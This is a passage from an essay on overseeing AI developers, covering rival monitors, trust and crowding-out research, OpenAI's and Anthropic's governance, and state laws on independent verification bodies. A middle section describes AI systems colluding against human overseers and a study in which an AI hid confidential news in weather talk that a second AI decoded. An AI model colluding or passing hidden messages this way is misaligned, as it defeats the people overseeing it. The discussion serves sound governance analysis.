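Hiriart and colleagues studied a different division, between a monitor who inspects a dangerous firm before any accident and one who investigates afterwards. They assumed that large bribes are disproportionately hard to pay, perhaps because they are easier to detect. A single monitor who does both jobs can spread a bribe over more occasions, keeping each payment small. Separating the jobs removes that option and makes the inspector worry that the investigator will later uncover both the misconduct and the bribe. In the model, separation makes bribery cheaper to prevent, and investigations after accidents become more common.

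Hiriart and colleagues give the example of Canadian aviation. For many years the Department of Transport set safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed airlines and investigated crashes. An honest investigator might have had to blame colleagues in the same department. Concern about this grew until the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The American Department of Energy later did the opposite, combining an office that developed safety policy with one that oversaw safety at its sites. Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this was wise.

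Other models give less reason to multiply officials. Hiriart and colleagues cite Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in which several officials have power over the same firm and each demands a separate bribe, so total bribery becomes excessive. All these results are theoretical, and they assume officials calculate far more carefully than most real ones do. They show that separation can make corruption harder under stated conditions, but not how often real governments meet those conditions.

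### Setting AI systems to watch one another

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, takes the case for rivalry much further. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argued that societies have only ever curbed powerful wrongdoers by setting members of the elite against one another in arenas with rules. He lists five such arenas: markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He calls the result reciprocal accountability. In court, for example, a lawyer will spot another lawyer's trick sooner than a juror will, and is paid to defeat it.

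Brin would apply the same method to AI systems, because he expects that soon only they will be quick enough to catch one another cheating. Each system would need a separate identity that others could check, so that it could not escape blame by hiding among copies of itself. The systems should be roughly equal in strength, and they would earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power, for exposing behaviour that people dislike. Brin thinks this could keep working long after human regulators had fallen behind, because the systems doing the monitoring would improve along with those they monitor.

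On his blog, Brin (2023) agreed with a reader that competition among AIs needs rules and referees. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he says he also wants the competing AIs to differ in type and design. The detection formula gives a good reason for this, since systems built alike will probably share blind spots.

Brin (2026) again called reciprocal competition "really the only method that ever tamed human predators". This is too strong, because all five of his arenas depend partly on people who do not cheat when they could, such as referees, who cannot be rivals of both teams, and scientists who report their data honestly even though nobody is likely to repeat the experiment. History has no clean test of rivalry without trust, so we cannot tell from it how much rivalry contributed. Brin does say of his own proposal, "I don't know that it will work."

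*Gaming the Future* makes a similar argument, explicitly modelled on the American Constitution. In it, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann doubt that anyone can work out which values a vastly capable AI should have, let alone ensure that it has them. They prefer many specialised systems with different goals, none large compared with the rest. Each system would have a reason to uphold the rules, because they would let it trade with all the others. A Foresight Institute text credits Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* with an early and influential version of the idea that many powerful minds could restrain one another.

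They also think that a single dominant AI would be dangerous even before anyone built it. A country that expected a rival to build one might attack first, whether or not it was right. Countries would have less reason to attack in a world of many modest systems. The chapter quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actors.

### Would the AI systems stay rivals?

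Critics reply that capable AI systems would gain more by cooperating with one another than by informing on one another to humans. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare having AIs monitor one another to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children pay informers from a chest of treasure until the sociopaths are strong enough to take it.

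A real weakness in Brin's scheme is that extra memory and processing power can keep an AI system loyal only while humans decide who gets them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems would be most tempted to collude when humans were using them to help build something that would keep humans in charge for good, because any system with other plans would know that this was its last chance.

*Gaming the Future* concedes part of this. It describes a study in which de Witt and colleagues gave an AI confidential bad news about Microsoft but allowed it to talk about the weather. When they asked whether to invest, it remarked on clouds gathering on the horizon. People missed the hidden warning, but a second AI decoded it and changed its investment advice. The chapter also points out that AI systems might be able to read one another's code and so make promises they could not break, which humans cannot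 do. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann warn that such systems might cooperate with one another better than people can.

Madison's scheme relied on corrupt bargains being hard to make. Human plotters have to recruit others, who may refuse or talk, and have to trust each other without being able to read each other's minds. An AI system that could copy itself might not need to recruit anybody. Systems from the same developer, trained in similar ways, would also lack the different origins that Madison thought would keep officials from conspiring. The researcher Rose Hadshar, whom Qureshi quotes, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities will carry over to AI.

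These arguments don't prove that AI systems would collude. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the systems have their own goals and can pursue them against human wishes. If such abilities develop slowly and humans keep control of the computers and electricity for a long time, rewards for informing might remain worth having for just as long. The systems might also have incompatible goals and find no bargain that satisfies them all.

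Rivalry could fail to protect people even if the AI systems never colluded. Two landlords may watch each other for timber theft and still both evict their tenants. The officials in Madison's system had some reason to care about the public because voters could dismiss them. AI systems that checked one another would need some similar reason to care about people, so people would have to keep control of something the systems needed and could not simply take.

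AI developers raise a milder version of the same problem. A developer gains by exposing a fault that only a competitor's model has, but it gains much less if its own model shares the fault. If every model on the market shares a danger, there might be no developer with an interest in exposing it.

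## The case for trustworthy actors

A danger shared by every developer's model may come to light only if someone reports it despite having nothing to gain. That person will probably work for one of the developers, since hardly anyone else is close enough to notice it. Defenders of trustworthy actors think a lot of safety comes from people acting this way. Most would keep some monitors, but they think monitors depend on good conduct that monitoring cannot produce and may even damage.

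### What monitors miss

Imagine an engineer who gets an odd result from a safety test late on a Friday. The score is within the permitted range, so she can file it and go home, or she can stay and find out why it is odd. The record will look equally tidy either way, and an inspector who reads it later can't know what she half suspected. A rule would not settle the matter, because staff who had to investigate every oddity would never finish a test, and a list of the oddities that matter would leave out the ones nobody had met yet.

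Closer measurement can make this worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the part that is not. Suppose a safety team spends 20 hours a week on required tests and 20 on an open-ended search for new dangers. If its bonus depends on the number of tests, it may well spend 35 hours on tests and five on the search. Every figure the monitor collects will improve, but the team will be much less likely to find anything new. In some versions of the model, the employer does best by paying a flat salary with no bonus, which only makes sense if the staff will do a decent job without one.

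In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that when monitors cannot really see the work, they check the organisation's own system of controls instead. An auditor who can't tell whether a surgeon made a wise decision can still check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing decisions and whether somebody signed the form. Power thought some organisations respond by setting up a department to satisfy the auditors and leaving the real work alone, so the audit reveals little. Others reshape the work to suit the audit, which may be worse. His book is more an interpretation than a measurement, and it does not establish that unaudited organisations do better.

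The philosopher Onora O'Neill took up Power's phrase "audit explosion" in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from the lectures, described professionals who served the indicator rather than its purpose. A school has reason to choose an exam board with easier papers. A hospital can shorten its waiting list faster by favouring certain procedures, even if other patients need treatment more. These people are not cheating, since they are doing what the system rewards. O'Neill also argued more generally that no guarantee is complete, so even elaborate measures to stop people betraying trust must rely on trusting somebody.

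Her evidence that the new accountability had failed is weaker than that argument. She pointed out that reports of mistrust had grown in the same years as the audits, but she had already argued that such reports are a poor guide to whom people trust. Professional freedom had also led to disasters. The English family doctor Harold Shipman was able to murder more than 200 patients over about two decades, partly because colleagues trusted him and nobody was comparing death rates.

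O'Neill proposed "intelligent accountability", which would leave institutions some room to govern themselves and have them explain their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. This is still monitoring, but it relies more on experienced judgment than on checklists.

### How control can weaken good motives

A more serious objection than monitors missing things is that they do harm through crowding out, in which controls or payments weaken people's own motives to behave well. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey used this idea against Hume's knave principle in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), arguing that distrustful laws risk destroying the good will that citizens and politicians start with. He still wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, but thought it should convey trust and give citizens a direct part in decisions.

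Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) objected that designers who write rules for the worst actors ignore how those rules affect everyone else. If strict rules turn decent people into knaves, they add to the danger they were meant to reduce.

In the earlier algebra, crowding out means that a company's scruples, *h*, fall as the chance of detection, *p*, rises. Better detection then helps only if it adds more to the expected penalty, *pL*, than it takes from *h*. The company in the earlier example would save $100 million by skipping a safety test and would face a $200 million penalty if caught. Suppose it would at first give up $45 million rather than skip the test, and that closer monitoring reduces this amount.

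| Chance of detection | Expected penalty ($m) | Remaining scruples ($m) | Total ($m) | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 45 | 105 | Yes |
| 40% | 80 | 15 | 95 | No |
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |

The figures for scruples are invented, but Bohnet, Frey and Huck found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. *More Order with Less Law* (2001) reports that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. When enforcement is weak, people deal only with partners they expect to be honest, so a person gains business by being honest. Moderate enforcement makes people less careful about choosing partners but is too weak to deter cheating. A government that adds a little monitoring to an industry that relied on trust could therefore make it less safe.

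The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that incentives do this damage mainly through the message people read into them. A fine or bonus backfires when people take it to mean that their employer thinks they are lazy, or that everyone expects them to be selfish. Bowles describes how Boston's fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day allowance in December 2001. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The Financial Times review of the book explained that turning up over the holidays had been a duty and was now something firefighters "could buy their way out of". But this is a single episode, and the firefighters may also have been angry about losing a benefit.

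*In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in *Public Choice*, disputes the claim that distrustful constitutions are to blame for bad politicians. It argues that politics makes knaves under any constitution, and that people in office develop more virtue with constraints than without them. If so, removing the constraints would not restore politicians' virtue.

### Fines at the nursery gate

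The most famous evidence for crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait when parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. After week 16, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

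| Average late pickups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents had rarely been more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to what a babysitter would have charged for the extra time. But about nine pickups in ten were still on time, and most of the parents' sense of duty, or their fear of annoying the teacher, seems to have remained.

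Crowding out is only one explanation for these results. Gneezy and Rustichini proposed that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. The fine suggested that the worst they could expect was to pay 10 shekels, and cancelling it did not restore the earlier uncertainty. The difference matters to a regulator. Even a well-designed penalty may do some harm if fines destroy scruples, but if the problem is that fines reveal weak enforcement, the regulator can avoid it by keeping a severe penalty in reserve.

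Gneezy and Rustichini found the effect again in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which tracked individual families at ten centres. They also let a sceptical colleague, Ariel Rubinstein, telephone the managers to ask about the study. Lateness rose at the six centres with a fine and rose further when the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before than among those who had usually been punctual.

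A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which started fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town designed the scheme with a working group that included parents, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study had no control group, and the scheme differed from Haifa's in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but the town managed to punish lateness without leading parents to treat the fine as a price for being late.

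### The hidden costs of control

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested control without fines in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their game, a worker received 120 points and could pass some to an employer, who got two points for each one given. The employer first chose whether to impose a minimum gift or leave the worker free to give nothing. A selfish worker would always give as little as possible, so an employer who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

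When the minimum was 5 points, workers gave about 25 on average if the employer trusted them and about 12 if the employer did not. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. The gap nearly closed at a minimum of 20, because the extra points that selfish workers were forced to give made up for what the others held back. About seven in ten employers chose to trust when the minimum was 5 or 10.

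In another version, the experimenters set a minimum of 10 instead of leaving it to the employer. Workers gave more than those whose employer had imposed the same limit. They apparently minded being distrusted more than being restricted. This is encouraging for regulators, because a law that applies to every company does not imply that any particular one is untrustworthy.

The original result looks rather large compared with later findings. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two versions with weaker control four times, with 476 participants, and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012) and found that crowding out was common. They found crowding in, where incentives strengthened people's better motives,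 less often. Crowding out is therefore real, but it depends too heavily on how people interpret a control to be a general argument against monitoring.

### From individuals to companies

Parents and students in these experiments faced small sums and acted for themselves. Company directors answer to shareholders, take advice from lawyers and may lose business to competitors if they hold back. They may have treated fines as a cost from the start, in which case a fine would have little sense of obligation to crowd out. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought that no parent would come late if the fine were very large. The Haifa finding therefore applies best to small penalties, such as a $1 million fine for releasing an untested model when the developer is worth more than $1 trillion.

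Crowding out is more likely among a company's staff, and individual employees, like the engineer with the odd result on a Friday, tend to be the first to notice dangers. If her employer answers each new regulation with another form, she may come to see safety as the compliance department's job. Who imposes the control also seems to matter. In a 1995 study of 116 managers at Dutch firms, Harry Barkema found that close supervision by their own chief executive was associated with shorter working hours, while monitoring by a parent company was associated with longer ones. Hours are a crude measure of good conduct, and the managers were not choosing between safety and profit. Still, the result fits the laboratory finding that people resent control most when somebody they know has chosen to impose it.

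Crowding out is therefore a better reason to design monitoring carefully than to leave companies alone. A regulator could set the same demanding standard for every developer and explain the danger it addresses, but let each developer's engineers decide how to look for problems.

### Distrust in the structure, trust between people

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite thought that society could have both strong checks and trusting relationships. In *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998), he accepted that distrust can damage a workplace, but noted that more trust also gives people more opportunities to betray it. He proposed building distrust deeply into institutions so that people could safely trust one another in daily life. For example, a bank can require two signatures on every large payment. Because the rule covers every large payment, asking for a second signature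 doesn't imply that the first cashier is under suspicion. The two cashiers can be friends because neither has to wonder what the other does alone with the money.

Braithwaite applied this to regulators through what he called a regulatory pyramid. An inspector starts at the bottom by trying to persuade a company to fix a problem. If that fails, the inspector moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally taking away the company's licence. Most cases end near the bottom, where the two sides can treat each other as honest because both know the company could eventually lose its licence. Asnières had built a small pyramid of this kind, with its working group and its power to exclude a child.

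This is a good answer to Frey, but it leaves two difficulties. First, the threat at the top of the pyramid has to be believable, and a government that would never dare to close a leading AI company can use only the lower steps. Second, checks need people who will carry them out even when it is awkward. If the second cashier signs whatever a friend puts on the desk, the bank is no safer than it would be with one signature.

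### OpenAI's board

AI companies have tried to write safeguards against themselves into their legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit rather than to investors. On paper, the board could dismiss the chief executive, and most directors had no financial reason to keep him because they were supposed to hold no shares.

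On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. Altman was back within five days, and two of the others who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

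The directors had every legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its staff, who could get jobs elsewhere. Many employees also stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Madison's condition about secure pay covered the directors but not the staff they needed to carry out their decision. The board also lacked information. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

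None of this shows that the board was right about Altman. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. The old board might also have kept more support if it had explained its decision. But a board that can enforce its decisions only by persuading the company's employees has less power than its legal documents suggest.

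In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. When it completed a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of a new for-profit company and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee at the foundation could stop the release of a model. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The attorneys general had done more to preserve the nonprofit's control than the nonprofit had on its own.

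### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave people outside the board a role in overseeing it. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company and holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's share of the board would grow from one of five seats to three as the company matured.

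By 2026 the board had seven seats. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined it, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four board seats filled by the trust was vacant. That vacancy ended the majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

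The trust also depends on the shareholders, because the original design allowed a large enough majority of them to change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Outsiders still can't determine whether it could, because the trust agreement is not public.

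Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its public share offering, made it clearer who those shareholders would be. One special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would still elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

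This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic. Founders who want to delay a risky model don't have to fear losing control to shareholders who want faster profits. But if the founders want to release it, the trustees can resist only as long as the founders and employees let them, so for now the public is relying mainly on the character of seven people. The legal purpose adds little, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as leaving the company "wiggle room".

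The trust may matter more when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to take control once enough of them have gone, which would at least address the problem of finding trustworthy successors. But he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The three directors it had in place in October fit that description. They were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. To judge whether a new model was safe, they would have to rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

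## The case for private monitors licensed by government

Most government officials are no better placed than Anthropic's outside directors to judge whether a new model is safe, but they can call on specialists who are. The third group in this debate therefore proposes that the government decide how safe a technology has to be and that private specialists check whether each company meets that standard. The government would also have to keep the specialists honest.

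### Responsive regulation

Much of the thinking comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite. The book explains why Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid should work even on companies that care only about money. Suppose a company and an inspector deal with each other for years. Both save money if the company obeys the rules and the inspector stays out of court, but the company saves even more if it cheats while the inspector cooperates. The inspector does best to cooperate at first, punish cheating, and forgive the company once it has put things right. The pyramid needs several steps because factory owners know that an agency whose only penalty is closing the factory will hardly ever use it.

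Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted companies to do more of the regulating. Under what they called enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own safety rules, and the government approves them and punishes violations as if the rules were its own. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting and have to tell the government if managers overrule them. This suits an industry whose machinery changes quickly, because the people who write the rules know the machinery. It also lets a company write weak rules and hope that a friendly inspector approves them.

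Their remedy was a third player, a public-interest group such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. It would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator ignored a serious violation, the group could act alone. Several groups could compete for the role, so a company that won one of them over might soon have to deal with another.

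Workplace safety regulation in the Australian state of Victoria partly works this way. Since 1985, safety representatives elected by workers have been able to order an employer to fix a hazard, and to stop work themselves when the danger is immediate. They know the site and could be hurt if it is unsafe.

A public-interest group in this position opposes the company it monitors, within an otherwise cooperative system. It may leak secrets or prefer a public fight to a sensible settlement, and a company will cite both risks as reasons to exclude it. Later schemes for AI have kept the private checking but mostly left out public-interest groups.

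### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that companies buy regulation from private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark worked for OpenAI when they published the first version in 2019, so each time he worked for a company that the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark think current approaches to AI have two faults. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislators and officials can't turn a broad aim such as fairness into precise technical requirements quickly enough. Governments have therefore left the detail to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mainly of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. This creates the second fault, a democratic deficit, because the engineers end up making political choices.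 Leaving standards to a private body did not matter much in 1836, when the Franklin Institute drew up safety standards for steam boilers, because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program.

The standards may not even supply the missing detail. One international standard for managing AI requires a business to set its own objectives and assess itself against them. Outsiders also have trouble getting access to such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards available in the summer of 2022, under a licence that prohibited sharing them.

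The 2019 version used commercial drones as its example. First, the government sets a target, such as no more than ten serious accidents per million flights. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every drone operator must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator sets detailed requirements, checks that the operator meets them and penalises violations. It may also invent new tools. For example, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a private regulator of banks might require continuous automated sampling of a bank's transactions, which few public agencies could build.

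The regulators compete to meet the target at the lowest cost and with the least disruption. They must not compete on the target, so a regulator can't attract operators by tolerating 20 accidents per million flights. The government audits the results, and a regulator can lose its licence if its clients keep missing the target or if it defers to them. Private regulators are therefore accountable both to the government that licenses them and to the companies that choose them.

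England and Wales have a small version of this for legal services. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees several regulators, and a firm that handles house sales can choose between two of them. Hadfield and Clark hope AI regulators could work on a much larger scale, holding licences from many countries at once. Governments could recognise one another's tests or set stricter targets of their own, perhaps at a higher price.

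The design works best when failures are frequent enough to count. If a regulator's clients have 100 drone accidents per million flights instead of ten, the government will soon notice. Catastrophes caused by AI would be too rare to expose a lax regulator this way. Suppose the government will accept a risk of one in 1,000 per year, and a private regulator lets a developer run ten times that risk. The developer still has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, in which case the regulator will have a spotless record when its licence comes up for renewal. The government therefore has to judge the regulator by its methods instead of by outcomes. That requires technical knowledge, which the government hired private regulators because it lacked.

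Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances. Such markets would probably handle ordinary harms, such as fraud or biased hiring, better than the rare disasters that worry people most about frontier developers.

### Protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, who later helped draft the White House's 2025 AI plan, proposed a voluntary version of this arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opted in and kept its certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

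Ball thinks that judges and juries would otherwise make AI policy one lawsuit at a time, with results developers couldn't predict. The protection is also meant to keep certifiers honest. If the government withdrew a certifier's authorisation for ignoring violations, all the developers it had certified would lose their protection until they found another certifier. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even one that was cheap and pleasant to deal with.

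The weakness of the inducement is that a person harmed by a misused model would find it harder to win compensation from the developer, whether or not the certifier had done its job. Developers would also have less reason to be careful because they would no longer fear being sued, so the certifier's checks would have to be good enough to make up for that.

### Paying for vigilance

How hard private regulators look for problems depends partly on how the government pays them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to compare two payment methods. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught.

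In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Only regulators that invest have any chance of catching an unsafe company, but the investment costs more than the fees it brings in. Companies see the regulator's choice and then decide how to behave. Unsafe companies develop AI faster and usually win the race to market, though they may cause a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company forces it to slow down. Over time, companies and regulators learn by copying the most successful strategies.

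Suppose that the government's payment is 3, that care costs a regulator 1, and that a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 80% of the time. If the government later discovers every miss, regulators earn the following amounts on average:

| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant payment, careful regulator | Vigilant payment, careless regulator |
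|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The first row, where companies respond to their regulator, matters most. A careful regulator deters violations, so it finds none and earns no bounty. It then cuts its staff, and the companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment instead rewards the regulator for the violations it prevented. Bova and colleagues conclude that bounties destabilise the market, while vigilant payments can keep good regulators in it. This is a problem for the case for rival monitors, which often rests on rewards for proving misconduct.

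Vigilant payments have problems too. In the last row, where the companies are safe whatever happens, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one because there is nothing to miss. An industry with a long clean record may therefore end up with regulators who have stopped looking. The payments also work only if the government discovers enough of the misses. With the figures above, if it discovers no more than a third of them, a careless regulator earns at least as much as a careful one in the first row. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to remain vigilant itself.

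They also found that when nobody knew how large the risks were, a regulatory market balanced safety against needless delay much better than direct government regulation. But the model assumes 50 companies, 50 regulators, and a government strong enough to make every company use one of them. It also assumes that companies can tell a careful regulator from a careless one while the government cannot. This is quite plausible, since the companies see the regulator at work every day.

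### What the laws provide

American states have begun to write parts of this idea into law. They usually use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private body that a government approves to check AI developers against safety standards. Supporters hope developers will want an IVO's approval the way makers of electrical goods want a safety mark. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, calls them an alternative to both traditional regulation and industry self-regulation. It says it takes no money from AI companies.

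Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, confirms this. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate IVOs. An IVO will have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity are among the grounds it must consider.

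No developer has to hire an IVO. A developer that wants to hire one can choose any IVO the state has designated and pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't give IVOs a right to see anything, so their access will depend on what the developer agrees to. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at a particular company.

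The legal protection is slight compared with what the bill first offered. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. An early draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had the state's Attorney General designate the private bodies for three years at a time. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise. That presumption was removed before the bill passed. Under the enacted law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This could help either side, since an injured person might point to an audit whose warnings the developer had ignored.

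AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits auditors from checking their own work or having interests that would impair their independence, though reasonable pay from the company does not count as one. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

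One of the best provisions in AB 1405 requires auditors, who have no right to demand access, to report any material gaps in the evidence and systems that the company made available. Its weakness is that the report goes to the company, and the law does not require the company or the auditor to publish it. An earlier draft also prohibited auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final law prohibits them from seeking a job there only during the audit, so an auditor can start work for the company within days of finishing.

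Connecticut has gone further towards certifying models. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot, running from October 2027 to March 2031, in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and target levels it will use, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. This differs from Fathom's description of the state as setting the safety goals, which is what Hadfield and Clark recommend. A private body could end up making a political choice that Hadfield and Clark would leave to government, unless officials are willing to rewrite its proposal.

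Participation is voluntary, and the act does not specify who pays. A verified developer can use its verification as evidence when a private person sues over injury or property damage, but only for kinds of harm the IVO had approval to check. It cannot use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. A developer that misled the IVO, behaved recklessly or failed to make a correction the IVO required cannot use its verification as evidence at all.

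The act is tougher on the IVOs. The department can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the cause was a serious fault in the IVO's methods. This resembles the vigilant payment in that the IVO loses by missing a danger. But the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins, and few serious harms are likely to have come to light by then.

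Virginia has so far ordered only a study of whether licensing IVOs is feasible. A legislative commission must report by 1 November 2026, as the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) records. The bill as introduced would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026).

| Law | Who approves the checker? | Who chooses and pays it? | What may it see? | What protection does the developer gain? |
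|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants one | What the developer agrees to show | An audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it |
| California, AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | Usually the company being audited | What the company shows, with any material gaps noted in the report | None |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Department of Consumer Protection | The developer chooses, and the act is silent on payment | What the developer agrees to show | It can use verification as evidence in some private lawsuits |
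| Virginia, study | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled | None |

None of these laws requires developers to submit to a check, but Illinois adopted one that does in July 2026. MLex (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo third-party audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, as they did both California bills. The two approaches could work together, with one state creating demand for auditors and another deciding who qualifies.

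Congress had passed nothing comparable by September, when both companies and Newsom were still urging it to act. The Trump administration had promised a voluntary assessment scheme in a June executive order, but critics complained that it was keeping the details private. For now, a developer's main reason to hire an IVO in California or Connecticut is that customers or courts might view the developer more favorably.

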